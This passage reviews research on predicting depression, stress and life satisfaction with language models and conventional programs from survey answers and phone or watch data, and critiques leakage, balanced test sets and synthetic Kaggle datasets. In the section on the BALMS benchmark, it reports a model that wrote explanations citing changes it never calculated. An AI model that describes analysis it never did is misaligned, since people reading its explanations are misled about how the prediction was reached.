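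The risk score is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers. If it gives "Yes" 0.12 and "No" 0.28, with the rest spread over other words, the risk is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28), or 0.30. This differs from asking a chatbot to write down a percentage, but both scores need calibrating.

Sha and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models against conventional programs on the same dataset:

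| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning | 0.637 | 46.1% | 74.4% |
| XGBoost | 0.748 | 65.4% | 74.9% |
| CatBoost, another program built from decision trees | 0.774 | 64.7% | 76.3% |
| MDD-LLM 8B | 0.857 | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| MDD-LLM 70B | 0.892 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

Fine-tuning raised the smaller Llama's performance from well below that of the conventional programs to well above it. Taken at face value, the results show that the larger Llama detects depression from data on sleep, alcohol, work and cholesterol about as well as the PHQ-9 does from symptoms.

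### Reasons to doubt the 0.89

Most of the inputs hardly differ between the depressed participants and the others. Median sleep was seven hours in both groups. About 35% of the depressed participants usually had trouble sleeping, compared with 28% of the others, and classifying everyone who reported this as depressed would give an AUC of about 0.54. Income, education, employment status and cholesterol did not differ statistically significantly. A model can combine many weak predictors into a stronger one, but an AUC of 0.89 is high for inputs that differ so little.

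The self-harm question may be part of the explanation. Its answer is missing for 70% of participants without depression but only 33% of those with it. Flagging everyone who answered the question, whatever their answer, would give a sensitivity of 67%, a specificity of 70% and an AUC of 0.68, which is better than the untrained Llama did with all the inputs. The difference in missing answers probably arose because UK Biobank asked about self-harm in an optional online questionnaire that also asked about past depression, so people who skipped it had one less way to be counted as depressed.

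This is an example of leakage, in which the inputs contain a trace of the answer that would not be available in real use. An employer can't tell whether the supervisor is depressed by checking if she filled in a particular form for a research study. Leakage alone does not explain why the language models beat conventional programs that used the same dataset. But researchers often fill in missing values before training conventional programs, which would have kept those programs from using the pattern here. Repeating the comparison without the self-harm question would show how much it matters.

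Another problem is the share of depressed participants in the test records. They make up 4.6% of the full sample, but the reported predictive values are arithmetically possible only if they make up about 43% of the test records. The two groups were evidently balanced, a common step when one is rare, and this raises the base rate and therefore the positive predictive value. In the paper, 80% of the people the larger model flags are depressed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure would be 20% in the full sample.

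Balancing also makes the larger model's accuracy of 83.8% look better than it is. Always answering "No" would be 57% accurate on the balanced records but 95% accurate on the full sample. If the training records were balanced too, depression would be almost ten times as common in them as it really is, and the model's predicted probabilities would be far too high until someone recalibrated them.

### One model for several surveys

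A conventional program needs the same columns in every record, so a company that changes its survey has to train the program again. Records written as text don't need matching columns. In *LLM-Based Schema-Aware Split Learning*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) turned coded answers into phrases such as "sleep duration: less than 5 hours" and fine-tuned one language model on four public surveys with different questions. In their main design, each institution keeps its raw answers and sends only intermediate calculations to a central server. They do not claim that it is impossible to recover the raw answers from these calculations.

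The model was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples per dataset raised its score from 0.229 to 0.665, and the score averaged 0.708 in the design that keeps raw answers local. The score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the text of the model's answer matches the right answer, with half credit for a neighboring severity level. It is not an AUC, and it does not show how many distressed people the model missed.

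Showing the untrained model ten solved examples raised its score only to 0.279, but this comparison was unfair. To avoid giving away the answer, Syfullah and Khalil removed every example with the same answer as the test record, so for a yes/no question, all ten examples had the opposite answer to the test record.

They also trained a conventional neural network for tabular data on each dataset separately. It averaged 85.2% accuracy, which they treat as the upper limit for their approach. They scored the language model by text similarity, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

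To limit leakage, the researchers removed the outcome from the inputs and kept all records from one person in the same part of the data. But both kinds of model did best on a dataset built around the DASS-42, a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. One task on this dataset is to state depression severity, which can again be calculated by adding up symptom answers included in the inputs. The fine-tuned language model scored 0.788 on this dataset, and the conventional network reached 97.2% accuracy. On a general-population survey with few informative questions, the language model scored 0.444 and the conventional network reached 71.9%.

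Syfullah and Khalil trained the broadest version of the language model on all four surveys, then tested it on new respondents to the same surveys. They did not test it on a survey outside its training data, which an employer with its own questionnaire would need it to handle.

### Records of people who do not exist

*Automatic Sleep Disorder Classification Using Large Language Model Prompting* reports using language models to help design and evaluate classifiers that identify sleep disorders from a dataset called Sleep Health and Lifestyle. The top classifier, with 91.9% accuracy, was a support vector machine rather than a language model. A support vector machine is a conventional program that looks for the boundary that best separates groups.

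Kaggle's *Sleep Health And Lifestyle Dataset* has 400 rows with age, occupation, sleep duration, exercise, stress, blood pressure and daily steps, and a label of insomnia, sleep apnea or neither. Its creator states in the dataset's description that the data are "synthetic and created by me for illustrative purposes". *Lifestyle Factors and What They Tell Us About Sleep Health*, by Sui, Orth and Heraclio, also describes the dataset as simulated.

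A model's accuracy on invented records measures how consistently their creator connected the columns to the labels. If the creator labeled most of the stressed office workers as having insomnia, a model can learn that rule and score well, whether or not the rule holds for real people. The records don't describe real patients, so no clinician could check the diagnoses. Even so, *Advanced sleep disorder detection using multi-layered ensemble learning*, a 2025 journal article, describes the same dataset as enabling comprehensive investigations of sleep disorders and cardiovascular health.

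Artificial records can legitimately be added to training data, provided that the model is tested on real people. Khan and colleagues tried this with their random forest, and the AUC fell from 0.882 to 0.879.

Kaggle is a website where anyone can share data, and it hosts many health datasets of unclear origin. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues investigated two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They found 124 published papers that used them, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. The datasets met none of nine criteria for documenting where data come from, and journals have retracted seven of the papers, according to QUT (2026), an Australian university. Syfullah and Khalil also took two of their four surveys, on student depression and general mental health,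 from Kaggle, and they cite only its pages as the source.

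## Language models given survey answers without training

A model trained on thousands of labelled records can learn how often people who sleep five hours are depressed. If an employer pastes a supervisor's answers into a chatbot without such records, the model has to rely on associations between sleep, work and mood that it learned from text. Direct tests of this approach seem rare, especially for groups such as health workers. The larger studies test predictions of related outcomes: life satisfaction, stress and anxiety inferred from personality, or recovery from depression.

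### Direct tests

The test most like the supervisor's case comes from Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*. They hid some of each respondent's answers in public surveys and had language models predict the hidden answers from the rest. One survey covered 3,025 employees, who rated their stress on five levels. According to the paper's appendix, the inputs included hours of sleep and exercise, overtime, commuting distance and job level. The main text mentions only age, gender, job level, department, education and employment type.

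In a second survey, 736 people described their music habits and rated their anxiety, depression and insomnia on 11-point scales. A third survey, with 292,364 records, asked whether stress was growing. The inputs for predicting this included occupation, family history and treatment. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two small versions of Llama 3, all released in 2023 or 2024. The table gives the share of people for whom the models chose exactly the right option.

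| Hidden answer | Options | Random guessing | Models without examples | Models with five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (employees) | 5 | 20% | 12.7–18.5% | 10.4–24.3% |
| Anxiety (music survey) | 11 | 9.1% | 6.5–9.6% | 7.0–10.3% |
| Depression (music survey) | 11 | 9.1% | 8.9–10.5% | 8.9–9.8% |
| Insomnia (music survey) | 11 | 9.1% | 8.3–10.4% | 7.1–17.8% |
| Growing stress | 3 | 33.3% | 32.3–34.6% | 33.5–34.2% |

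Without examples, no model did meaningfully better than chance. Musical taste is poor evidence of insomnia, so the employee survey is the more relevant test, and every model did worse than chance on it. Most employees (59.7%) chose the lowest stress level, which explains the poor results. A program that predicted that level for everyone would have been right about 60% of the time, but Llama 3.1 mostly predicted the four higher levels.

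Zhao and colleagues conclude that stress has little connection with the profiles they supplied, but their result doesn't establish this, because a model trained on the same records might have found a connection. Exact matches are also a harsh measure, because a model that placed every employee one level too high could rank them almost perfectly and still score close to zero.

The same measure can overstate how well a model predicts individual answers. The models matched 33% to 39% of the employees' answers about job satisfaction, well above the 20% expected by chance. But most employees reported high satisfaction, and Llama 3.1's answers followed roughly the same distribution. Drawing answers at random from that distribution would also beat 20%, so the result doesn't show that the model could tell satisfied employees from dissatisfied ones.

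Solved examples in a prompt can change how often a model predicts each answer. Using travel survey data, Zhao and colleagues found that a model predicted one means of transport for 82% of trips when every example showed it, and for 58% when none did. An employer who includes two depressed and two healthy employees as examples could therefore push the model toward calling far too many people depressed.

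In Sha and colleagues' comparison, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B detected depression in UK Biobank records somewhat better than chance. But it is also a small model from 2024, and none of these scores show what newer and larger models can do.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, ran a far larger test using World Values Survey responses from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. The survey is international and covers attitudes and living conditions. Each prompt listed one person's country and their answers about topics such as age, education, income, health, employment, religion, trust in institutions and sense of freedom. The model estimated the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this estimate with the person's own rating.

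In the life satisfaction study, as in the supervisor's task, the model has to estimate a state of mind from structured answers about a person's circumstances. The study also includes a proper comparison with conventional statistics, which the tests on stress and insomnia lack. However, life satisfaction is not a diagnosis, because a contented person can have insomnia and someone can be very dissatisfied, perhaps because they are poor or lonely, without being ill.

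Ordinary linear regression had a mean absolute error of 1.37 points. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B each had an error of 1.57 points, Gemma 3 27B had an error of 1.80, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell in between. All four language models are smaller or cheaper models from 2024 and early 2025.

The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the records, or about 51,200 people, before testing it on the rest, while the language models were given no solved examples. The regression still had an error of 1.37 points after learning from tens of thousands of people in the same countries. The language models' extra error of 0.20 to 0.43 points comes from using associations from text instead of measured ones. A better language model could remove this extra error, but reducing the total much below 1.37 points might require more informative questions.

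Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare a gap of 0.4 points to the change in life satisfaction from unemployment or marriage, which is about as large. This is a little misleading because only Gemma's gap was that large, and it was a rise in average error rather than a change in anyone's satisfaction.

All the methods were most accurate for people who rated their satisfaction between 6 and 8, and least accurate for those who rated it 4 or below. Regression shows this pattern because it predicts values closer to the average when the evidence is weak, but the language models showed it more strongly. For screening, this pattern matters more than the average size of the errors, because an employer looking for people in difficulty would get the least accurate estimates for those people.

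### Overweighted and underweighted answers

To see how the models used each answer, the researchers ran the same regression five times. The outcome was people's real satisfaction in one run and a different language model's predictions of it in each of the other four. The results show how strongly each answer is related to real satisfaction and to each model's predictions.

All four models gave too little weight to income and people's sense of freedom, and too much to how important people considered democracy. All except Claude also overrated education, which has only a modest relationship with life satisfaction after controlling for income, employment and marriage. The models also overestimated how much lower life satisfaction is among people who are unemployed or in poor health.

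The researchers suggest that the models give too much weight to themes prominent in public discussion, where education often stands for success. This is plausible, though the regressions can't show where a model got an association. The low weight on freedom could also affect predictions about job strain. The study did not test this, but if the same bias applies, a model would give too little weight to the supervisor's lack of say over the pace of her job.

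The models also underestimated differences between countries. After accounting for people's circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are considerably more satisfied than their circumstances suggest, but the models predicted no extra satisfaction for them, or even less than their circumstances suggest. The models also predicted only slightly below-average satisfaction for Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest adjusted scores. Every prompt named the person's country, so missing information does not explain the error.

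Errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. Their evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that predicted nearly the same score everywhere would also make large errors in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, where people are much less satisfied than average.

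To correct the bias, the researchers then told Claude that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people elsewhere, and repeated the predictions for 14 countries. Claude's estimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved closer to the real values, although a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, even though the added sentence did not mention them. Giving a model the correct base rate for a group can therefore improve its average prediction for that group, but its predictions for other groups need to be checked too.

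### An experiment with invented variables

The same study tested how models apply a new finding. The researchers invented traits with no real connection to life satisfaction, such as listening to unicorn voices every day or having a dinosaur companion. They had another model write fake research papers claiming that one trait in a pair raises life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations and the other lowers it by as much. The tested models received these papers before making their predictions.

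The researchers placed five statements that changed gradually in meaning between the two traits of each pair. In this case, the statements ranged from hearing messages from mythical beings to keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The papers mentioned none of these five traits, so a model that applied the findings only to the traits in the papers would treat people with any of the five alike.

GPT, Gemma and Llama gave higher or lower predictions depending on which end of the series a statement resembled. This pattern reversed when the papers reversed the two effects, and it did not appear with papers about unrelated invented traits. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but by too little to be statistically significant.

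The researchers conclude that these models treat similar wording as if it meant the same thing. That may be too harsh, because the experiment had no human comparison, and a reader who believed the paper about unicorn voices might reasonably expect something similar of messages from mythical beings. The experiment does show how a model can extend an association beyond the evidence for it. For example, a model might treat "works nights" and "works late" alike, although a fixed night shift and an occasional late evening may affect sleep quite differently.

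### Stress and anxiety from 20 personality answers

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, predicted stress and anxiety from personality rather than lifestyle. Their data came from 816 people in China who had completed ten questionnaires online during the COVID-19 pandemic. One was a 20-item test of the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The other nine included the Perceived Stress Scale and measures of general tendency to be anxious, resilience, coping and self-compassion.

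The researchers gave a model one person's answers to 20 personality items and told it to fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is easier than predicting stress from working hours, because some personality items are close to symptoms, such as the one about frequent mood swings.

The paper's main result is an R² of 0.92 for Gemini, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. It is easy to mistake this for the accuracy of the stress and anxiety scores, but Liu and colleagues calculated something else:

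1. They measured how strongly the scales correlate with one another across the 816 people. Anxious people, for instance, tend to be more stressed and less resilient.
2. They calculated the same correlations from the model's invented answers.
3. They plotted the model's correlations against the real ones and measured how closely the points followed a straight line.

They call this a second-order measure because it compares relationships between scores instead of the scores themselves. A high value means that the model reproduced which traits go together in the group, but not that it gave the right people high scores. The R² was 0.91 when the analysis left out the personality scores. If the model's completed questionnaires were shuffled so that each person received a stranger's full set, the correlations between the predicted scales and the R² would not change, but the predictions would be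 useless for any individual.

Liu and colleagues also report accuracy for individuals. For the five models they examined in detail, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.37 to 0.44. Squared, these correlations mean that the predictions account for about 14% to 20% of the differences between people. They are averages across all the scales, so the figures for stress and anxiety could be higher or lower. They are similar to the correlation of 0.4 assumed earlier for the lifestyle score, which would identify about 40 of 100 depressed employees at a specificity of 85%.

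The researchers chose the second-order measure because the individual correlations depend on how closely personality is actually related to stress. That relationship limits how well any model can predict stress from personality, so a low correlation may not mean the model is poor. This is a good reason to use the measure when studying what a model has learned about psychology, but the limit still applies to someone who wants to know whether the supervisor is stressed.

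### Exaggerated correlations

When the researchers plotted the correlations between scales in Gemini's answers against those in the real data, the line had a slope of 1.42. Two scales with a correlation of 0.50 in the real data would therefore have a correlation of roughly 0.70 in Gemini's answers. All the language models had slopes above 1. Their answers made people look more consistent than they are, with anxious people almost always stressed and calm people almost always coping well.

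Liu and colleagues argue that this exaggeration removes noise. People misread questions, lose concentration or answer in a passing mood, and these random errors weaken the correlations between questionnaires. A standard formula describes the effect:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale A × reliability of scale B)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a scale has no random error. It averaged 0.75 in the human data. For two scales with that reliability, the observed correlation is 75% of the true one, so the true correlation is 1.33 times as strong, which is close to 1.42. When the researchers corrected the human correlations in this way, the slopes for all the language models fell to around 1.0.

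As further evidence, the researchers report that among the 309 people who had not rushed through the questionnaires, correlations were slightly stronger than in the full group, with a slope of 1.08. Models with steeper slopes also predicted individuals better. When the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12.

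With little noise added, regression exaggerated the correlations even more than Gemini did, so Gemini's exaggeration may also have a less favorable explanation. Both methods predict every scale from the same 20 answers, so their predictions leave out everything about a person that those answers don't contain. Some of that is noise, but some is real information. A calm, well-organized person may be badly stressed because of a sick parent or a new shift schedule, and a prediction based on personality would miss that stress.

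The models' written reasoning shows that they captured the general type of person but made poor use of individual answers. Before answering, they often condensed the person's 20 answers into a short description, such as a sensitive, pessimistic person who worries a lot. Liu and colleagues compared the answers mentioned in this reasoning with those that mattered in a regression on the real data. The models gave each of the five traits nearly the same importance as the regression did, with a correlation of 0.98. For the individual questions within a trait, the correlation was only 0.21.

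A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches its answer, so the researchers tested the summaries directly. When the five models received only these short descriptions of a type of person, without the 20 answers, their average individual correlations were 0.35 to 0.40, only slightly lower than with the full answers. The descriptions therefore contained most of the information the models could use.

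### Recovery from depression in 390 patients

More detailed records do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of 390 patients at a South Korean hospital who were starting treatment with a single antidepressant. Each record was a structured text with the patient's symptoms, severity and stress scores, other illnesses, blood measurements and prescribed drug, and whether the patient had improved by at least 20% after two weeks. The models had to predict whether the patient would be in remission, meaning almost free of symptoms, after 12 weeks.

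In this study a "yes" is the good outcome, so false reassurance appears as a false positive: the model predicts remission for someone who does not reach it. 142 patients reached remission and 248 did not. The published percentages convert to these numbers of patients:

| Model and prompt | Correct "yes" | Wrong "yes" | Correct "no" | Wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o1, lowest reasoning setting | 129 | 169 | 79 | 13 |
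| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, highest reasoning setting | 102 | 96 | 152 | 40 |
| The same Claude model, with a research summary | 102 | 94 | 154 | 40 |
| The same Claude model, with the question split into parts | 69 | 45 | 203 | 73 |

At its lowest reasoning setting, o1 predicted remission for 298 of the 390 patients (76%), but only 36% reached it. More than half of its remission predictions were wrong. With more reasoning, o1 predicted remission somewhat less often, but even at the highest setting it did so for about 59% of the patients who did not reach it.

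Park and colleagues judged Claude with a research summary to be the best setup. An AI research tool produced the summary by searching the literature for links between the patients' characteristics and remission. The setup's sensitivity and specificity averaged 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It predicted remission for 196 patients, 94 (48%) of whom did not reach remission. Its overall accuracy was 66%, and predicting no remission for every patient would have been 64% accurate.

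The summary corrected the count by only two patients and more than tripled the cost. The researchers chose the best of 12 combinations of model, setting and prompt using the same 390 patients, which tends to make the chosen combination look slightly better than it would on new patients.

Splitting the question into parts cut the number of falsely reassured patients to 45, but the model then missed about half of those who recovered. Changing a prompt's wording can therefore trade one kind of error for another, much as changing a threshold would. A user who compares only overall accuracy might not notice.

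The researchers also trained conventional programs on the same data, and these averaged between 61% and 74% on the combined measure. The language models scored in the same range without this training. The study had too few patients to show which approach is better.

Three doctors rated the medical correctness of Claude's explanations at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but they saw only the 256 cases that the model had predicted correctly. The ratings therefore don't show whether its explanations for the 134 wrong predictions would have sounded less convincing, which a doctor or patient would need to know before judging a prediction by its explanation.

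### Predicting the type instead of the person

A model may have to estimate depression from little information. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025), a study on improving randomized trials, includes an example prompt about an invented participant, a married, 45-year-old Hispanic man who finished high school, has a job and joined the study for money. The prompt tells the model to act as a clinical psychologist and choose one of five levels of depression for him. The only clue to his mood is a comment that he had hoped the study's app would help with mood swings.

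A model can answer such a prompt only by treating the man as typical of people who fit his description. Some of the resulting error is unavoidable. If 10 people give identical answers and three of them are depressed, a method that uses only those answers cannot identify the three. At best it can assign all 10 a risk of 30%. A language model that has not been trained on survey data adds another error, because it has to estimate that share from patterns in text instead of from a count of such people.

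*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes how a model can assume details that a prompt doesn't state. If a prompt says that someone is 65, a model may respond as if the person were also retired, in poorer health and on a lower income, because these things often appear together in text. The actual person may be none of these. Similarly, a model could infer from "warehouse supervisor" a level of education or a way of coping that the supervisor never reported.

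Researchers have tested models as digital twins, in which a model is given a detailed profile of a real person and asked to answer further questions as that person would. One dataset covered 2,058 Americans and 17 tasks on judgment and decision-making. Six models, some of them from 2026, had an average accuracy of 68% to 72%. But for individual questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was usually below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks, chance could explain the correlation.

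Correlations within each person's set of answers were much stronger. The two results are compatible. Suppose almost everyone agrees that honesty matters and disagrees that they enjoy waiting in line. A model that gives everyone the average answer to both questions will match most people's patterns well, but it will not detect who values honesty more than others do. An employer who wants to know which employees are depressed needs to know how employees differ from one another.

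The twins' answers also varied too little from person to person. Powdthavee compared six current models and found the same for life satisfaction, so the problem is not limited to older models. To correct this, Zhang and Ma stretched the predictions for personality questions to match the distribution of real answers, but the correlations for individual questions went down. Stretching gives the group a realistic spread of answers, but it doesn't show which people belong at the extremes.

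*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting personality from people's writing. Low average error did not prove that a model had responded to the individual, because in many setups the predictions stayed close to the population average or the model's default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

The digital-twin results suggest which inputs help, though none of them test depression detection. For personality, Zhang and Ma found that a profile limited to the most relevant answers worked nearly as well as one with every available answer. Age, sex and other demographic details alone worked poorly. If the same holds for depression, adding the supervisor's commute, diet and job history to the prompt would improve the prediction less than asking her about her mood.

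## Language models given records of sleep and activity

A smartwatch and a phone can record a person's sleep, steps, heart rate and phone use without requiring the person to answer questions. Researchers call this passive sensing. It produces far more data than a survey, but the data come as long rows of numbers with gaps, which language models handle less well than sentences.

### From sensor readings to a prompt

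*Health-LLM* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a prompt format that several later studies reuse. The simplest version gives two-week averages, such as 812 steps, a resting heart rate of 66.54 beats per minute, 487 minutes of sleep and a mood of 3 out of 5, and asks for a score. A longer version lists the daily readings in order, with "NaN" ("not a number") for any that are missing. The prompt can also include the person's age and sex, or a definition of the score. In tests of 12 models on ten tasks, such additions improved performance by up to 23.8%. A small model that the researchers fine-tuned did best on eight of the ten tasks.

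The person entered the mood rating in that prompt themselves, so a model that predicts stress from the prompt is partly using one self-report to predict another.

Sensor readings and a person's own account of the same habit can differ. The supervisor says she exercises once a week, but her watch might count 14,000 steps a day because she walks around a warehouse. A watch estimates sleep from signals such as movement and pulse, so it may count an hour of lying still and worrying as sleep. Its readings don't depend on her memory, but they don't show why she slept badly or whether it bothered her, and they stop while the watch is charging.

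These studies also use self-report as the reference standard. Most use the PHQ-4, which has two questions about depression and two about anxiety, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 12.

### From classification to written summaries

Englhardt, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *From Classification to Clinical Insights*, using GLOBEM, a dataset of phone and Fitbit records from 497 college students. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 a table of 16 daily measurements over 28 days and asked whether the student was depressed. The 90 test records were evenly split between PHQ-4 scores of 0 and scores above 5, with no borderline cases. PaLM 2 did best, with 55 correct answers (61.1%). A random forest trained on 384 other records got 48 right, and random guessing would get about 45. The researchers judged even the best result far too low for clinical screening.

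The models' answers also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-3.5 always answered "no". GPT-4 answered "yes" for 98.9% of the records when the prompt included the DSM-5 description of depression. All three models always chose the middle of the range when asked for a severity score instead.

Englhardt and colleagues therefore proposed that models write summaries of the data for a therapist and patient to discuss. Eight mental health professionals tried this with GPT-4 and were generally interested. They wanted it to point out patterns and suggest questions, but not apply diagnostic labels. About a quarter of GPT-4's analyses contained at least one wrong number.

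### Language models against a constant guess

*BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger test, in which five models predicted daily mood, daily stress and weekly anxiety from one or two weeks of data. It compared their errors with those of a program that uses no sensor data and always predicts the average score from the training data.

The models were Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. Each ran in four systems:

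- The first puts the whole record into one prompt, using the format from *Health-LLM*.
- A simple memory system stores past days and retrieves the three most similar to the current one.
- A layered memory system also stores parts of days and written daily summaries.
- PHIA, a tool-based system, lets the model write and run code to analyze the record.

With and without step-by-step reasoning, that makes 40 combinations for each score.

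| Score | People tested | Error of always guessing the average | Lowest language-model error | Combinations that beat the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (1–5) | University students in Mongolia | 0.58 | 0.41 | 9 of 40 |
| Stress (1–5) | 16 people with Fitbits | 0.48 | 0.45 | 3 of 40 |
| Anxiety (0–3) | One group of GLOBEM students | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 of 40 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest error on all three outcomes, though DeepSeek's model tied with it on mood. Its lead on stress is only 0.03 points and comes from the best of 40 combinations, tested on data from 16 people. The stress prompt also included the person's own mood rating.

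The lead on mood is larger, but another constant guess could have a lower error than the average. If 70 of 100 people rate their mood 4 and 30 rate it 3, always guessing the average of 3.7 gives an error of 0.42, while always guessing 4 gives an error of 0.30. A model that usually gives the most common answer could therefore beat the baseline without learning anything from the sensors. Wu and colleagues do not report the error of always guessing the most common answer.

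However, the baseline uses the group's real average, so a model that ranks people well can still score worse than it. The benchmark does not report how well the models rank people. It also tested none of the largest models available in 2026, so these results don't show the limit of what those models can do.

### What reasoning, tools and memory changed

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's error in all 12 combinations of system and score, in one case from 0.87 to 0.51. It also lowered the error of DeepSeek's model, which is built for reasoning, in 11 of the 12. The other three models did worse on mood and anxiety in every system when they reasoned first.

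Claude had its lowest stress error, 0.45, when it wrote code, but also its highest anxiety errors, 1.41 without step-by-step reasoning and 1.27 with it. To find out why this approach often failed, the researchers examined its runs with the larger Qwen model, which predicted a stress score of 3 on 77% of days and an anxiety score of 2 in 86% of cases, almost regardless of the data. The average stress score was close to 3, so the stress error was fairly low, at 0.57. But most students had low anxiety, and predicting 2 so often produced an error of 1.52.

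Much of the model's code printed no results or used invented cutoffs, such as 20,000 steps. In eight of the ten stress runs that the researchers traced, the model used up its allowed turns and had to answer anyway. It then wrote explanations that cited changes it had never calculated.

When the larger Qwen model used memory to retrieve only similar days, a longer history cut its error by about 29% for stress and 9% for anxiety. When the whole history went into the prompt, more days made its predictions worse. Extra sensors did not reliably help. With a single prompt, removing the phone data and keeping only the watch data lowered the model's anxiety error from 0.86 to 0.80, the same error as always guessing the average.

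### Good explanations of wrong scores

Wu and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to grade the written explanations. They gave it the sensor data, the real score, the prediction and the explanation. It checked six kinds of reasoning about time, such as comparing two parts of the record or noticing a delayed effect. It also rated general qualities from 1 to 5, including clarity and whether the cited facts were in the data. The faithfulness rating measured whether the prediction followed from the explanation, not whether the prediction was right.

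Explanations could therefore score well even when the predictions were poor. With the simple memory system and step-by-step reasoning, Mistral's average error on anxiety was 2.58 on a scale from 0 to 3. Its explanations still scored 4.70 out of 5 for clarity and 3.81 overall, but only 1.46 for faithfulness.

Claude's explanations got the highest overall grades, but even a careful explanation needs checking because it can support a wrong prediction. In one of the paper's examples, Claude predicted an anxiety score of 2 for a student whose real score was 0, citing short sleep, few steps, more phone use and less varied movement between places. The researchers checked four of its claims against the data and found the numbers and days correct.

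However, three of the readings that Claude cited as signs of trouble were missing values. It counted a night with no data as reduced sleep, and two days with no step count as part of a "dramatic drop" in activity that suggested withdrawal. The student's phone kept recording on those days, so the student may have just taken off the watch. A therapist who saw only the explanation could easily miss this mistake.

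### How much a student's own history adds

The largest comparison with conventional methods is *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, January 2026). It used data from the College Experience Study, which followed 215 Dartmouth College students through their phones between 2017 and 2022. The models used one week of phone data to forecast whether a student's PHQ-4 score a week later would be normal, mild, moderate or severe. This is only partly a forecast, because the PHQ-4 asks about the previous two weeks, which include the week of phone data.

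The main measure was macro-F1. For each severity level, F1 combines sensitivity with precision, another name for positive predictive value:

> F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 is the average over the four levels, so the rare severe level counts as much as the common normal one.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Severe cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 55.2% | 0.18 | 0% |
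| GPT-4.1 with labeled examples | 59.7% | 0.44 | 38% |
| Logistic regression | 61.5% | 0.50 | 66% |
| Transformer | 64.2% | 0.58 | 49% |

The transformer in the last row is a deep-learning network trained on the students' data. Language models use the same type of network, but their developers train them on text.

Without examples, the language models' predictions depended more on the model than on the student. Two versions of Qwen3 classified every student as normal, a third classified most as moderate, and GPT-4.1 classified nearly all as mild. With labeled examples from similar or recent records, all four models reached a macro-F1 between 0.441 and 0.442. Feng and colleagues interpret this similarity as a plateau in performance, but it could also mean that the models mostly repeated the labels in the examples.

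The transformer's lead came largely from knowing which student each record belonged to. Without that information, its macro-F1 fell from 0.58 to about 0.29, and it found only 12% of the severe cases. The researchers trained it on each student's earlier records and tested it on later ones, so it could learn a student's usual level of symptoms. An employer screening someone for the first time would have no such history. The study also has no baseline that repeats each student's previous level, so it doesn't show how much the phone data add to that history.

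Kirovska and Pejović (2025), in *The Reports of My Capabilities Are Greatly Exaggerated*, tested GPT-4o mini as a stand-in for models small enough to run on a phone, where the data could stay private. Given ten labeled examples and two weeks of a student's data, the model predicted whether the student's PHQ-4 score was 3 or more. The table shows the accuracy of the best of eight prompts for each dataset.

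| Data | Always the more common answer | Random forest | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| College Experience, Android | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| College Experience, iPhone | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| GLOBEM | 51% | 78% | 54% |

GPT-4o mini narrowly beat the random forest on the iPhone data and the constant answer on GLOBEM. On the Android data, it did slightly better than its accuracy suggests. It found 53% of the students with raised scores, while the constant answer would have found none. Of the students it flagged, 41% had raised scores, compared with 32% of the whole group. But its accuracy on this dataset varied from 44% to 60% depending on the prompt, a wider range than most of the gaps between methods.

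The random forest's 78% should also be read with caution. The researchers describe only a 70/30 split of the data. If some of a student's weeks were used for training and others for testing, the program may have partly learned to recognize the student.

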